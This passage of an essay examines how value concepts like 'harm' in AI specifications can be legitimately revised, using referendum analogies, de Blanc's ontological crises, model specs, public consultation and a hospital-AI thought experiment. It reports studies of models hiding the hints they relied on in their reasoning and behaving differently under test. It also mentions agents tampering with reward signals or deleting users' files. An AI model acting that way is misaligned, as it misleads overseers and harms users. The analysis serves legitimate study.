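In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim described a paradox about losing a vote. Suppose Maeve votes against the 1983 clause because she thinks the constitution should not contain it, and her side loses. As a democrat, she now thinks the constitution should contain the clause because the majority chose it. But she hasn't changed her mind about its merits, so she seems to believe both that it should be there and that it shouldn't.

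Maeve judges the clause wrong on its merits, but she also thinks the state should carry out whatever voters decide. Wollheim's solution was that these two beliefs rest on different kinds of principle and so do not contradict each other. Most people who lose elections hold both kinds of belief without difficulty.

This works only if Maeve can keep her first belief. The referendum may have given her a duty to comply with the revised concept by following the rules that use it. But it gave her little reason to accept a duty to think with the concept, which would mean adopting it in her own judgements and coming to regard a fetus as having a right to life equal to her own. If Condorcet's assumptions had held, the size of the majority would have been strong evidence that she was wrong, and she should have reconsidered. Voters' agreement is much weaker evidence when they share a concept that may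 be defective.

Abraham Lincoln separated the two duties in a speech in June 1857. He called the *Dred Scott* decision erroneous and said his party would not resist it but would try to get the Court to overrule it. His restraint is easier to defend as a way of avoiding violence than as something he owed the Court. Nobody could justifiably have demanded the same restraint of an enslaved woman who had a chance to escape.

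Officials find it harder to keep compliance separate from thought, because their work requires them to reason with the concept. In 1992 Irish judges had to decide whether a fourteen-year-old girl, pregnant as a result of rape, could have an abortion. Whatever they privately thought of the 1983 clause, they had to work out what it implied for her, and they ruled that she could. A judge can do this without accepting the rule herself, much as an ethnographer can work out what the Sabbath forbids. But people who use a concept every day may come to accept it without noticing, so it matters that they can criticise it outside work.

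The law that Irish legislators passed after the 2018 referendum allows this kind of disagreement. A doctor who objects to abortion may refuse to perform one except in an emergency, but must arrange for someone else to take over the patient's care. She has to respect the patient's legal right, but she can still say that the voters were wrong and campaign to restore the old clause.

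## Applying the four tests to value concepts in AI goals

A company that trains an AI model usually tries to set both the rules the model follows and the concepts behind its answers. An Irish doctor, by contrast, can follow the law on abortion at work and keep her own view of what a fetus is. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both train their models to avoid harm, so somebody has to decide whether "harm" covers hurt feelings, or a loss the user has agreed to risk. That decision will affect many people who had no part in it.

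### Where the concepts are

Value concepts are easiest to find in the specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec mainly for people, including its employees, users and policymakers. Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* primarily for Claude and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Staff can revise either document by editing the text.

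The new text makes little difference until it affects training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank responses. Developers also pay people to rate answers, then train the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. A developer can revise a concept at this stage by changing the examples or the raters' instructions. Raters might also revise it unintentionally. In Levari's experiments, people widened their concept of "blue" as blue dots became rare. Similarly, raters who seldom see a dangerous answer might begin to mark milder ones as harmful.

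Training leaves the model with learned representations, patterns of numbers that affect how it handles cases nobody wrote down. Developers can't edit these like text, so they mostly change them by training the model further, then test it to see what changed. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways elsewhere. "Harm" can therefore cover different sets of cases in the specification, the ratings and the model's behaviour.

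### When a goal's terms disappear

A goal can also need revision because the agent's picture of the world has changed. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its programmers then replace its world model, the internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, with one based on quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it at all. This causes an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal is stated in terms that its new world model does not contain.

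De Blanc treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world. He considers simple world models with a fixed list of states. The current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is, and each state determines what the agent's sensors are likely to register. When a new model replaces the old one, its states need scores because the utility function only scores the old model's states.

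His method translates each new state into one or more old ones, with a probability for each match. The new scores follow:

score of a new state = sum of (probability of each match × score of that old state)

To choose the probabilities, de Blanc also translates in the other direction and tries to make each model a good simulation of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He measures the difference between predictions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A program then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total divergence, using only how the states behave and not their names.

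De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| New position | Matching old position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
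| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Goals defined by sensor readings would survive any change of world model, but he rejects them because people who build agents care about the world itself, and an agent that cared only about a signal might tamper with whatever produces it.

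Today's language models have no explicit list of scored states, so his calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But a developer who replaces a model with a more capable one faces a similar question about whether "harm" still covers the same things.

### A faithful translation that changes "harm"

Suppose a robot works in a care home. In its old world model, a resident is either well or harmed, and the robot loses 10 points for every hour a resident is harmed. Its new model adds a third state, frightened. Frightened residents have no injuries, and they calm down when the robot leaves.

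If the robot's only sensor is a camera that detects injuries, frightened residents look like residents who are well. De Blanc's method will probably match "frightened" to "well", and the robot will lose no points for frightening people. If the robot measures heart rate instead, which rises with both pain and fear, the best match may be "harmed", and the robot will lose 10 points for an hour of fear. If the method splits the match evenly, as it did in the middle of the corridor, the robot will lose 5 points.

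Each translation could be the best one available by de Blanc's standard. But the programmers who wrote "harmed" may have meant any kind of suffering, in which case the first translation narrows their concept. Whether harm includes fear now depends on which sensor someone bought. The method preserves what the old model could predict, but it uses no information about why residents want protection from harm. People have to supply those reasons, so it makes sense to test how they do it.

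### Reasons for the change and reasons for the answer

Outsiders can check whether a developer announced a change to its specification, explained it and answered objections. OpenAI argues that publishing rules constrains change because any change must then be explicit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, including a new section meant to discourage emotional reliance on the model and another on users under 18. But the notes are often brief, and OpenAI decided early on not to publish a blog post about every update.

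Anthropic has also been criticised because people may struggle to follow its explanation. The company chose precision over accessibility and assumed that some of the constitution's topics would interest human readers less. Yuval Shany objects that this assumption is neither obvious nor explained, and that Anthropic should have written a version better suited to the public (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). His criticism is fair by Gutmann and Thompson's standard, since people can't dispute a reason they can't follow. Developers have had little independent guidance to work from, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observed when they published their own in November in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

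A model can also give reasons for a particular answer. Researchers can test whether it relied on those reasons by asking the same question repeatedly and changing one detail, which nobody can do with a judge's decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but researchers can test them the same way. If a model refuses a request and cites physical danger, they can remove the danger, leave everything else unchanged and see whether it still refuses.

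### Small steps and a check against past cases

OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law. The Spec includes hard requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without stressing the need to justify the business ethically.

Under Horty's reason model, a developer could treat this example as a precedent that ranks the user's wish to start a lawful business above the harm tobacco does. If a later version of the AI lectures a user who wants to open a whisky distillery, and the relevant factors are the same (a lawful business and an unhealthy product), the new answer reverses the earlier ranking. The developer should then correct the AI or openly overrule the tobacco example. If the user had said he planned to sell to schoolchildren, the developer could distinguish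 the two cases. A program could run this check on thousands of stored cases before each release, although people would still have to choose the factors.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, used Horty's formal account of reasons to build an agent that learns its ranking of reasons from individual rulings. The agent must deliver a package across a narrow bridge, from which people sometimes fall into dangerous water. At first it ignores a drowning person. When a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, it adds a rule linking a person in the water to a duty to help. Later rulings can teach it which duty comes first if it can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge.

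In her prototype, a program with fixed rules played the judge. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a consistent ranking from cases, but not that people would agree on the rulings. The design improves on ordinary ratings by making the learned reasons and priorities explicit, so other people can inspect and contest them.

Checking each release only against the previous one would miss gradual drift. OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the requirements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples each. A developer could also test its newest model against a specification from two years earlier and publish the cases where the right answer has changed, so that people could judge the whole change at once.

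### What a rollback restores

An old specification is easy to restore. OpenAI keeps a public archive of every version since February 2025, so anyone can read what the company used to require.

A developer can also restore an old model if it has kept a copy. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. Going back becomes harder to justify as time passes, because the old model's concept of harm comes with its old mistakes in arithmetic and programming. Few customers would give up two years of improvements to recover one definition. Retraining the current model on the earlier concept would be more useful, but it may not reproduce that concept exactly.

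Neither kind of rollback undoes what the model has already done. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs because its revised concept of harm did not cover their loss, restoring the old concept will protect other families' photographs but will not recover the deleted ones.

A revision would clearly fail the reversibility test if it made the model resist later correction. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) welcomes a new section that requires OpenAI's models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code similarly requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide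 development from 2027. As with Oregon's first list of medical treatments, people can object while a mistake can still be fixed just by changing the text.

### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) was one of several attempts by developers and researchers to consult people about a model's values. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which shared about half its concepts and values with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

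But the organisers left out statements that divided the participants, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty. This is a sensible way to find shared principles, though it doesn't help much with the concepts people disagree about, which are where they most need a legitimate procedure.

In 2025 OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people in various countries how the company's models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed the text in response to some of the disagreements and cites the project as one reason for its September 2025 revision. The company decided which disagreements to act on, so participants could give advice but could not refuse a revision.

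Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a more elaborate method in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot asked 500 Americans what mattered to them in contentious cases, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and summarised each person's answer as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. These judgements form a "moral graph", which gives more weight to values that people widely regard as wiser. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the result fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

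This method tries to deal with disagreement, and its participants accepted the result unusually readily, but the chatbot helped them put their values into words. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and that the wording can change the answers. They also argue that AI systems help shape what their users value. If a company consults people who have used its chatbot for years, some of their agreement may be engineered consent, even if nobody intended it. Consulting some people who rarely use such products would be a useful check.

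In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests a smaller commitment. Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the constitution, and would say publicly if it overrode either. That would help with reason-giving, but one employee and one of the company's products can't consent for the public.

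### Scoring one revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also changed the status of a rule about side effects that it had added in September 2025, when its models were starting to take actions as well as answer questions. Under the rule, a model should minimise irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer approaches that people can reverse.

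The Spec has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. According to Mowshowitz, the October revision moved the side-effects rule from root to user level. This revises a concept because it changes what follows when a model classifies an effect as irreversible or disruptive, even if the same effects still qualify.

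| Test | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-giving | Partial | The changelog states the change in one line without a reason, although OpenAI explained the revision as a whole |
| Incrementalism | Partial | The rule survived, but it dropped three levels at once |
| Reversibility | Partial | OpenAI can restore the old text, but nobody can restore everything a model deletes in the meantime |
| Consent | Weak | OpenAI writes the Spec, and the people most exposed to side effects had no vote |

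OpenAI's general explanation was that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). That explains why the company would state its values more clearly, but not why users should be able to switch off this rule. A better explanation might be that people should control what happens to their own files. Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that the change had no practical effect, given what users could already do. If so, the change was smaller than it looks, and OpenAI could easily have said so.

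Consent is the most serious weakness. A user who overrides the rule accepts the risk for himself, but the side effects often affect others. If he tells an agent to clear out a shared drive and not to worry about what it deletes, his colleagues may lose their work. The Spec's other rules still apply to illegal and dangerous acts, but they may not protect a colleague's unfinished report. The company could have consulted people in the colleagues' position, or let users override the rule only for things they own.

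### Is self-determination a better test?

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She proposes judging a change by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone's values change legitimately if he suspects he is missing something in jazz and goes to concerts until he loves it, but not if a cult drugs and manipulates him into loving it.

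This criterion shows that the tests, as applied so far, miss a chatbot's influence on its users' concepts. A developer could consult widely on its definition of harm, publish its reasons and keep every old version, while its chatbot gradually changed what millions of users regard as harmful. The tests should therefore cover that influence too. For instance, a chatbot could tell users when it relies on a disputed concept and show them how its answer would differ under another.

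The self-determination criterion also has gaps, which Ammann partly acknowledges. She finds the case unclear when a recommendation system keeps showing someone jazz videos until he becomes obsessed. Nobody forces him to watch, but the company's interests influence what he sees. Children direct little of their own education, but some of it is still legitimate. The criterion is also about one person's values, so it can't settle which concept of harm should govern a system that affects two people who disagree. And no current model directs its own training, so the criterion would either make all training illegitimate or not apply to it.

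### Do developers have the authority to decide?

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a more fundamental objection in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They argue that everyone an AI system could affect should have good reason to accept its outputs, even on morally controversial questions. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on a written constitution, and conclude that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to think the outputs are correct, or a good political reason to accept them anyway.

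The public-input experiments support their conclusion about politics. A thousand people whom a company selected to answer its questions have no authority to bind everyone else. Better procedures could still narrow this gap in authority. A developer needs much less authority to set a default that users can change than to set a rule that nobody can opt out of, provided the change mainly affects the user who makes it. For rules that protect other people, legislators could set the limits and courts could hear complaints, as they do for other products. A company could also promise to answer objections from people its model has harmed, including those who aren't customers. These measures would give dissenters some reason to accept a rule they think is wrong, but developers have adopted few of them so far.

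### Can a test on documents reach the model?

A revision to a specification might pass all four tests but leave the model's concept almost unchanged. OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 Spec when the company published it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and promises to be open about the differences. New training data can also change what a model treats as harmful while the specification stays the same.

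Legal reformers have a similar problem when police officers ignore a new statute, so they check what officers do as well as what the statute requires. Developers can likewise give a model the same borderline requests before and after a revision, and let outsiders choose some of them. This can detect changes that nobody would find by reading the specification, though no set of requests covers every situation, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

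Suppose a developer decides that "harm" should no longer cover insults a user has asked for as a joke, and retrains its model. Testers then run 500 stored requests. If the model now writes the jokes and still refuses to write threats, the revision has probably had its intended effect. If it also writes some of the threats, its concept of harm has narrowed further than anyone approved. The reasons the developer gave for allowing jokes don't justify that extra change, so the developer should either retrain the model or defend the change separately.

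## Slow deliberation and sudden change in an AI's world model

Testers can run 500 stored requests through a retrained model in a day, but a public decision about what "harm" should cover could take years. AI companies now replace their models faster than any of the countries that put marriage to a vote or a court could finish the job:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 | 7 days |
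| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, July to September 2026 | 60 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, September to November 2026 | 69 days |
| Australia, first survey forms to new law, 2017 | 86 days |
| South Africa, the court's deadline in *Fourie* | 12 months |
| Taiwan, the court's deadline | 2 years |
| Ireland, the Convention's weekend to the first weddings | 31 months |

OpenAI released both Sol models within a week (Last Week in AI, 2026). Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026), and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from the two companies in the first 265 days of the year, or one every 19 days (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). At that pace, they would release about 50 during a process as long as Ireland's.

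Customers switch models quickly too. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the half-life of a model in use is six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If use halved every six weeks, about one four-hundredth of it would remain after the twelve months that South Africa's judges gave Parliament. A hospital would probably take longer to switch than software developers, who can change models easily.

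The models are also improving faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). If the estimate is right, a two-year deadline like Taiwan's now spans as much progress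 as four years did before.

These figures exaggerate the mismatch in some ways. METR measured skill, and a model can get better at mathematics without changing what it counts as harm. The members of Ireland's Convention deliberated about marriage for only one weekend, and most of the 31 months went on drafting, legislation and campaigning.

### Who sets the pace

When a concept changes between versions of a model, the developer sets the pace. It can hold back the new version until people have reviewed it, and the main thing it loses by waiting is business. But a thorough outside review may take longer than the developer wants to wait. METR's review took about a week longer than the interval between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

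Changes that happen while a model is in use are harder to catch. An AI agent that works on a task for weeks may keep notes on how it classified earlier cases and follow them in later ones, so the concept it applies can shift without retraining. The company running the model may also change how it runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested one fixed version of a model in June and again in August. One component of its bias towards yes or no answers had halved, while another had stayed exactly the same. The researchers conclude that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not.

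In either setting, a discovery can unsettle a concept by removing the reason for drawing its boundary in a particular place, even if the word survives in the new world model. In an ontological crisis, the word itself disappears from the model.

### How abrupt are the changes?

Researchers have mostly measured behaviour across model versions, or concepts inside a single model, so the evidence about how value concepts change is indirect. Some of it suggests gradual change. A concept in a language model often corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers the model computes. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked these directions for ordinary words, including "greeting" and "police", over 200 steps of training by reward. In the layer used to compare individual words, every direction ended within about 15 degrees of where it started. But "greeting" is not a value concept, and a model probably changes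 less in one short training run than from one generation to the next.

Behaviour shifts more noticeably between model generations. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive versions of four open model lines on the same 200 trustworthiness items. Scores changed by 6 to 9 percentage points on average from one version to the next, so the study recommends repeating such tests for every major release. However, a score can change because a model refuses more readily, so these shifts don't prove that the models' concepts changed.

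*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared three families of models instead of successive generations. Probes, which detect a concept in a model's internal state, mostly kept working when the researchers translated them from one model to another. Steering directions, which push a model towards the concept, usually lost more of their effect. Two models might therefore represent the same people as patients but differ in how that affects their behaviour.

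Gradual change can also look sudden from outside. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of a small reasoning model on medical advice, each with a larger share of subtly harmful advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers still looked normal at a harmful share of 75 per cent and became visibly worse only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the share rose, in line with readings of the model's internal state. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on, its default setting, could miss most of the change and mistake the last stage for a sudden one.

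The most abrupt changes occur within a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated right from wrong answers to questions about ethics. After a user declared an "opposite day" and the model had seen a few examples, the direction sorted the answers the wrong way round. It may have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers looked for a direction for factual answers that still worked on opposite day. That direction also reversed during a conversation about whether the model was conscious, but only for questions on that subject. The results for basic science questions changed little. Replaying a script that the model had not written was enough to cause the reversal.

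Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role. If so, the change should end with the conversation, unless the system saves its conclusions for later. An easy precaution is to give the same evidence to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

### A hospital's patients and its snails

Suppose a teaching hospital uses an AI system to allocate drugs and schedule procedures, and tells it to protect patients from avoidable pain. The hospital has always used "patient" to mean people. Its research wing operates on 200 pond snails a week, without pain relief, to study memory. While reviewing recent papers for a neurologist, the system finds strong evidence that snails feel pain.

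If the hospital meant "patient" to cover any creature in its care that can suffer, the system has only learned a fact, like Haslanger's visitor with her redbuds, and should apply the existing concept to snails. If the hospital meant only people, protecting snails would revise the concept. The system should not decide alone which meaning was intended by calling its new policy a correction, because any revision could avoid the four tests that way.

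**Keeping the old concept and pausing.** The system could go on protecting people and pause for instructions only when it cannot tell whether "patient" applies. This keeps it predictable and requires no new agreement. It would help with human brain tissue grown in a dish, which the old concept may not clearly include or exclude. But the old concept clearly excludes snails, so the system would never pause over them and the operations would continue. If the hospital's reports record only patients' pain, staff may not notice that there is something to discuss.

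The hospital could have the system pause whenever new evidence undermines the reason for excluding something, but the hospital would have to define what pausing means. Cancelling the operations might delay research that could help people with dementia, while leaving everything as it is would not help the snails.

People can deliberate about a type of surprise before it happens and agree on a rule for it. The hospital's ethics board, after consulting the public, might adopt a rule for cases where good evidence shows that an unprotected creature in the hospital's care feels pain. The rule would require the system to arrange pain relief, provided enough remains for patients, and to inform the board within a day. The judges in South Africa and Taiwan used a similar method when they specified what would happen if legislators missed the deadline. Such a rule can take effect within minutes and still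 have public agreement behind it.

The board would have to spend time on surprises that may never come, and its rule would still rely on concepts that might not fit new findings. If snails turned out to have a state only partly like pain, for example, the system would have to work out whether the rule covered it. Board members who had monkeys in mind might also be startled to find that they had protected thousands of fruit flies.

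The board's chair could approve a 90-day trial in which snails count as patients only for pain relief. The revision would lapse unless the full board ratified it, much as Britain's first abolition of the death penalty would have lapsed without a further vote. The hospital would learn the drawbacks of the change while keeping the option of going back.

The chair would be acting before anyone could refuse. The snails could also lose their protection because the board was busy, so the rules should require it to vote before the deadline. But repeated extensions would make the change permanent without anyone having decided on it, so the rules should allow only one. If every report called the snails "patients", staff might also get used to the idea, which would make their later approval less informative, so the reports could just say "snails".

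Ninety days is longer than the interval between recent Claude models, so the hospital might be using a different model by the time the board voted. The revision and its expiry date therefore belong in the hospital's written instructions, and someone should test that each new model follows them.

The system could defer to a human by asking the duty vet before each snail operation. She can look at the animal and is answerable for what she decides. But at 200 operations a week, she would get 40 questions every working day, and she may soon start approving them without reading them. Making a single decision about all the snails would save her time, but that would be setting hospital policy, which she has no authority to do.

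This method also relies on the system to detect doubtful cases. As Kaplan points out, a model describes itself using the same parameters that may have changed. A system whose concept has shifted may therefore report no doubt, so the vet should also see a random sample of the decisions that the system treated as clear.

### Can AI speed up the deliberation?

In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the "Habermas Machine", a system that writes statements a divided group might agree on. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one language model drafted statements from participants' opinions and another predicted how strongly people would endorse each one. Participants criticised the statements, and the system revised them.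 More than 56 per cent preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and views within the groups moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator.

The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so drafting quality is probably no longer the main obstacle. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, asks whether such a system could ease a trade-off described by the political scientist James Fishkin. It is hard to include many people, have them deliberate seriously and give them equal influence at the same time. A machine can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Human attention therefore still limits the pace of deliberation.

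*Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save a lot of time, but the representatives might all be wrong in the same direction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people values from a survey and had them talk to one another. With GPT-4o, an older model, fewer than 2 per cent drifted from the positions they took in their first two conversations. Yet the simulated population's values differed systematically from those in the survey. Checking for drift would not have revealed this distortion, because it was largely there from the start.

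Mediators could have their own slant. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than people did to care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. A slant towards care might favour the snails, but the snails' supporters could not then fairly complain if a different slant went against them. At least, the system whose concept is being revised should not also run the discussion.

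Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. In the snail case, everybody at the hospital might endorse a statement that all creatures deserve respect, but this would not settle whether the system should order the anaesthetic. A mediator should state the remaining disagreement as carefully as the common ground, and people should then vote on it.

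Choosing a panel in advance would probably save more time than drafting faster. A hundred local people, already selected by lot and briefed on how the hospital works, could receive the evidence about snails on a Monday and vote that weekend. Some panel members might refuse an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes evidence that certain groups are much less willing to accept one, so the panel would need human facilitators as well.

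### Which tests the responses meet

| Response | Reason-giving | Incrementalism | Reversibility | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old concept and pause | Weak: nobody has to defend the exclusion | Strong: the concept stays the same | Partial: the rule can change later, but past pain remains | Partial: people accepted the concept before the new evidence |
| Rule agreed in advance | Strong, if the board publishes its reasons | Partial: one rule may cover many creatures at once | Strong, if it only adds pain relief | Strong for surprises people discussed, weaker for others |
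| Temporary revision | Partial: the full defence comes at ratification | Strong: one purpose for 90 days | Strong: it ends by default | Weak until the vote |
| Defer to a human | Partial: the vet can record her reasons | Strong, though her rulings may drift | Partial: she can change her mind, but not a past operation | Weak: one employee decides |
| Deliberation with AI | Strong, if the mediator reports disagreement | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | Partial: more people take part, but a panel cannot bind everyone |

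Nobody can obtain the snails' consent, so under every response a person has to speak for them.

The responses work better together. An advance rule can get the snails pain relief on the first day, a temporary revision can continue it for three months, and the panel can use that time to advise on a lasting decision. Meanwhile, deferring to the vet is most useful for unusual cases.

### When waiting does harm

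Delay does harm if the old concept is wrong. A year of deliberation would cover 10,400 snail operations. If the evidence gave only a 30 per cent chance that snails feel pain, the expected number of painful operations would be 3,120. Pain relief at £2 a snail would cost £20,800 for the year, and someone who doubts that snails suffer could still think that worth spending. Stopping the research would be much harder to justify, since people with dementia might be worse off as a result.

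This suggests that while people deliberate, a system may add inexpensive protection but should not take protection away. If the system found evidence that some unconscious patients feel nothing, it should keep giving them pain relief until people had reviewed the evidence, because a mistake could hurt the patients badly.

The asymmetry only works when the added protection takes little from anyone else. An AI system in a maternity ward that provisionally counted a fetus as a patient could deny a woman treatment she is legally entitled to, and a reversal might come too late for her. The system should follow existing law and refer the question to people with the authority to change it. Someone who believes a fetus is a person will object that this delay also leads to deaths. Choosing a different interim rule would not avoid the problem, because every rule available in this case puts someone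 at risk if it is wrong.
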